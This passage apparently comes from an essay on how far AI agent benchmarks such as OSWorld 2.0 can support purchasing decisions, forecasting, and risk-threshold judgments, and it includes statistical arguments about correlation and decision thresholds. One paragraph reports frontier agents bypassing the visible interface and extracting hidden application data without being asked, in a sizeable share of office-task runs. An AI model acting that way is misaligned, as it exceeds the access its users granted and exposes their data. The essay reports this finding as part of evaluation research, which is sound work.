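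A trial on the firm's own jobs would supply the missing evidence about extrapolation, but it would need to be fairly large. With 50 jobs for each model and success rates near 50%, the firm could reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more.

#### Forecasting progress

OSWorld 2.0 is better suited to forecasting. A forecaster can tolerate scores that are too high or too low, as long as the error stays about the same over time. OSWorld 2.0 hosts all 31 of its websites itself, so its tasks won't break when a company redesigns its site, as tasks in the original OSWorld did. The partial score also helps because it is less noisy, even though a half-finished expense claim is of little use to an office.

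The rise from 20.6% to 44.3% is good evidence of rapid progress on tasks of this kind. It is much weaker evidence of exactly how fast progress is, since the comparison covers only two models from one company. If developers start training on the published tasks, scores will rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. The forecaster could check for this by having someone write new tasks by the same method, as researchers did for ImageNet.

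#### Deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold

Suppose a safety assessor wants to know whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack without help. A very high score on OSWorld 2.0 would be concerning, because such an attack also requires an agent to keep track of a changing situation over hundreds of steps. A low score would provide little reassurance, because the agents had to work from screenshots with a limit of 500 steps, and a model that struggles with a video editor may be excellent at using a command line.

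An assessor may learn more from the run records than from the scores. In 216 runs on ordinary office tasks, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%, though nobody had asked them to.

The three verdicts differ partly because the decisions need different evidence, and partly because the costs of error differ. Let $F$ be the cost of acting on a claim that turns out to be false, and $M$ the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting is the better choice when the probability that the claim is true exceeds

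$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a wasted purchase costs the firm twice as much as a missed opportunity, it should buy only if it is at least 67% sure that the model can do the work. If missing a dangerous ability is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the assessor should take precautions once the ability is 2% likely. Evidence that makes a claim 20% likely therefore justifies the precautions but not the purchase.

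Some theorists would not call this a difference in validity. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the meaning of a score and the case for using it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* also separates the two, but includes both in a full validity analysis. The dispute is largely about terminology. On either view, a sound interpretation of a score doesn't justify a decision without evidence about the decision's consequences.

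### If most benchmarks agree, why check each one?

Model scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, so someone who only wants to know whether this year's models are generally better than last year's can reasonably skip examining each benchmark this closely.

For most other purposes, correlation is not enough because it ignores the level of the scores. Two benchmarks can rank models in the same order while both greatly overstate how often models succeed at work.

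A high correlation also doesn't show which ability the tests measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) looks at whether tests of the same ability agree with one another, as they should, and whether the correlations distinguish that ability from others. If two tests of office work correlate at 0.9 with each other and also at 0.9 with a school maths test, we have little reason to think they measure anything specific to office work.

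### What a cheap test has to show

The objection that realistic long tests cost too much and come too late is harder to answer. Running them is often affordable. One pass through OSWorld 2.0 with Opus 4.8 cost about $7,800 at the original study's prices, a small expense for someone making a large purchase or a major safety decision. Building such a test takes far more work, and the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 more than doubled within about two months of the study. If a test's tasks took an agent several months, the developer would have released a newer model before the results were available.

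Evaluators therefore can't routinely run long tests on every new model, but they can occasionally run them on a few models to find out which cheaper tests to trust.

Scores on the original OSWorld did not indicate how often agents would fail on longer tasks. The benchmark's median task takes a person about two minutes. Frontier agents scored between 79% and 83% on it overall but completed only 13–21% of the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. The original scores also barely separated the leading models.

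Evaluators should use a short test to compare models only if it predicts results on the long test for new models that are close in ability and weren't used to choose the short test's tasks. Checking this takes more than a handful of models. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.8 across ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.95. Evaluators also need to repeat the check with each generation of models, since developers may learn to raise scores on the short test without improving results on the long one.

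Predicting another benchmark is still not the same as predicting work. If a cheap test has a correlation of $r_1$ with a long benchmark, and the benchmark has a correlation of $r_2$ with results at work, the correlation between the cheap test and the work can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If both correlations are 0.7, the correlation between the cheap test and the work could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so the cheap test might not predict performance on the work at all. If both are 0.9, it could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. Unless both correlations are very high, somebody has to compare the cheap test with the work directly.

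A safety assessor can't rely on correlations in the same way, because there are too few dangerous models to estimate them from. To show with 95% confidence that a screening test misses fewer than 5% of dangerous models, the assessor would need to run it on 59 models known to be dangerous and catch every one.

A more practical approach is to test steps that the dangerous task requires. If a model can't find any weakness in a poorly protected computer, even with good tools and many attempts, it can't carry out an attack that depends on finding one. Passing such a test would not show that the model could complete the attack, but it would justify running the expensive test.
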